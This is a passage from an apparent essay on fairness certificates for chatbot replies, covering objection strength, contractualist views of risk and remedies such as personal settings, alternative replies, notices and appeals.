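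Lee and Ren's own method limits the typical size of the error rate across many neighbourhoods of similar people. The version they focus on uses squared error rates, which give large failures more weight. If the ordinary average of the error rates is 10 percent, up to a fifth of the neighbourhoods could have an error rate of 50 percent. If the square root of the average squared rate is 10 percent, at most 4 percent of the neighbourhoods could have an error rate that high (0.1²/0.5² = 0.04). This protects much better against severe failures, but Anna could still be in one of those neighbourhoods.

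### How strongly people object

Anna may reject the reply because she thinks it insults her faith, while someone else may reject it because it is too long. Each counts as one rejection. Teh and Goldberg also study how far a choice exceeds each party's limit. In their chatbot example, one plan uses the cautious version for every conversation and another uses it for three-quarters of them. Only the customer rejects either plan, but the first exceeds the customer's limit on refusals by five percentage points and the second by two.

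Such shortfalls are hard to compare between parties, because exceeding a limit on harmful replies by a tenth of a point may be much worse than exceeding a limit on refusals by the same amount. Multiplying all of one party's scores and its limit by ten would also make its shortfall ten times larger without changing any of its yes-or-no answers. Teh and Goldberg therefore rescale the scores and measure how far a mixture of versions is from the boundary between the mixtures the party accepts and those it rejects.

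Yes-or-no answers sometimes reveal this distance. Suppose a customer comfortably accepts version A of a chatbot and rejects B and C. The developer tries different mixtures and finds that she accepts a mixture of A and B with up to 50 percent B, but a mixture of A and C with only up to 10 percent C. The drop from A to C must be five times as large for her as the drop from A to B.

Now suppose version A only just meets her limit. She rejects every mixture that contains any B or C, whether B is slightly worse than A and C is terrible or the other way round, so no number of questions can distinguish these cases. Teh and Goldberg prove that this happens exactly when a party rejects at least two versions and only just accepts each of the others. They suggest planning for the largest distance consistent with that party's answers, and show that no method can improve on this by more than a constant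 factor in the worst case.

A single fixed reply can't be mixed with anything, so the developer can't tell from one yes-or-no answer how strongly a person objects. The developer has to ask people to rate their objection, and one person's score of 20 may express the same displeasure as another's score of 0. Answers about consequences, such as whether a letter caused someone to miss a deadline, are easier to compare.

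Even with perfect measurements, the developer has to decide how much weight to give the strongest objections. Suppose option X misses the limits of all ten stakeholders by 0.1, while option Y misses one stakeholder's limit by 0.5 and satisfies the other nine. Option Y has fewer objectors and a lower average shortfall, 0.05 compared with 0.1. But if the developer squares the shortfalls before averaging, X does better, with 0.01 compared with 0.025 for Y. Teh and Goldberg's method works for any such power, but choosing one is a moral decision.

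### Prospects beforehand or complaints afterwards

Moral philosophers have a closely related dispute about risk. In T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, as Suikkanen summarises it, whether an action is right depends on whether we could justify it to others on grounds they could not reasonably reject. We could not justify an action to Anna merely by telling her that more people gained than lost. But contractualists disagree about what she can reasonably object to when nobody knew in advance who would lose.

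One view, ex ante contractualism, is that we should judge a policy by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, which rejects this view, defines it as choosing the action that satisfies the strongest individual claim, where claims depend on the value each person can expect in advance. Its best-known defence is Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015).

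The case for judging a risk by each person's prospects is strongest when everyone faces the same risk. Suppose a chatbot that answers medical questions openly is useful to all of its million users, but gives each of them a 1 in 1,000 chance of a distressing reply. A more cautious version distresses nobody and helps much less. If each user would choose the open version for their own sake, the developer can justify it to every one of them without trading one person's loss against another's gain. Choosing the cautious version to protect the roughly 1,000 people who will be distressed would worsen everybody's prospects, including theirs. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) adds that if objections based on actual outcomes count, it becomes hard to justify the risks that most public policies create.

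The other side considers the complaint of the person who actually loses. The developer knows from the start that about 1,000 people will be distressed, but not who they are. Learning their names would change nobody's outcome, yet it would turn 1,000 small risks into certain harms, and the policy might no longer be justifiable on the first view. It seems wrong for a policy to be justifiable only as long as nobody knows whom it will hurt. The people who lose also have to live with the result, and good odds beforehand don't make it any easier to bear. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* also acknowledges that if only expected outcomes matter, it is unclear how the first view differs from the cost-benefit analysis that contractualists wanted to avoid.

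Some philosophers look for a position between the two. Suikkanen would count both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* distinguishes risks that exist only because we lack information from objective risks, and argues that only objective risks should reduce the weight of a complaint.

That distinction matters for certificates because whether a person rejects a given reply is usually not a matter of chance. Anna would reject the voucher reply every time, and the 91 percent reflects only how little the developer knew about her. If objective risk is what counts, her complaint remains nearly as strong. The appeal to prospects works better for a chatbot that gives a bad reply in 1 conversation out of 50, at random, regardless of who is using it. It also works better over a long series of replies, provided the same people don't keep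 getting the ones they would reject.

Judging by prospects doesn't always favour the majority, either. *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John 2014) discusses the tension between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. Suppose a government can improve its letter about disaster relief by either simplifying the wording or changing the file format. Simpler wording would make each of five million readers 1 percentage point more likely to understand the letter, which helps 50,000 people. A new format would let 20,000 blind readers use it with their screen readers, which they can't do now. Simpler wording helps more people, but each blind reader has a far stronger claim. John argues that the prospects view fits our intuitions in many such cases, though perhaps not in all.

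### What to offer the people who reject

Even if a policy is justified overall, the developer may still owe something to the people it fails. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the prospects view can't explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive compensation. If their prospects were good enough to justify the practice, they seem to have no complaint left. Judging by actual complaints avoids this problem. Financial compensation would be disproportionate for most chatbot replies, but a developer has cheaper remedies.

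**Personal settings** let Anna supply the information the developer lacks. She could ask for facts without arguments on questions about religion, and a blind reader could ask for plain text. Barreñada and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where a risk estimate always describes a group but a doctor and patient can make a personal decision together. Settings replace a guess about Anna with her own answer, which no certificate can do. The developer should ask what kind of reply she wants, not what her religion is, because many people would rather not tell a company their religion. Settings also leave the extra work to the people the default suits least.

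A developer can offer an alternative reply to people who reject the first one. Suppose 10 percent of people reject the standard voucher reply, and 60 percent of those would accept a short list of sources instead. Then 96 percent accept at least one of the two. When a minority accepts only a different version, offering that version on request can satisfy everyone, whereas choosing between versions at random can't. The developer can certify the pair by showing the second reply to every rater who rejects the first, but it must then say that the claim applies to people who are offered a choice. This remedy suits differences in tone, emphasis and format, but it can't be used to give each person the facts they prefer.

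A notice under the reply can tell readers what the certificate does and doesn't cover. It could read, "At least nine in ten adults find this acceptable, but fewer than half of the members of some religious groups do." The notice doesn't make the reply more acceptable to Anna, but it warns her before she relies on it and shows her that the developer knows about the objection. Readers would soon stop reading vague notices if they appeared under every reply, so the developer should add one only to replies where it has found a real difference in acceptance.

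Appeal matters most when people can't look elsewhere. Dawid suggests that a law could specify which characteristics an official risk assessment may use, and that a person might then appeal because the assessment left out something relevant to their case. An appeal puts those facts before someone who can change the decision, whereas a certificate shows only how often people accept the system's outputs. Dawid would leave it to the appellant to make a good case. That seems reasonable for someone who dislikes the tone of an agency's letter, but too demanding for a blind applicant who couldn't read the letter and missed the deadline. The agency also needs enough staff to handle appeals. If it sends 100,000 letters and 8 percent of recipients reject theirs, it could face 8,000 appeals. When many appellants report the same fault, the agency should correct the letter for everyone, including people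 who never appealed.
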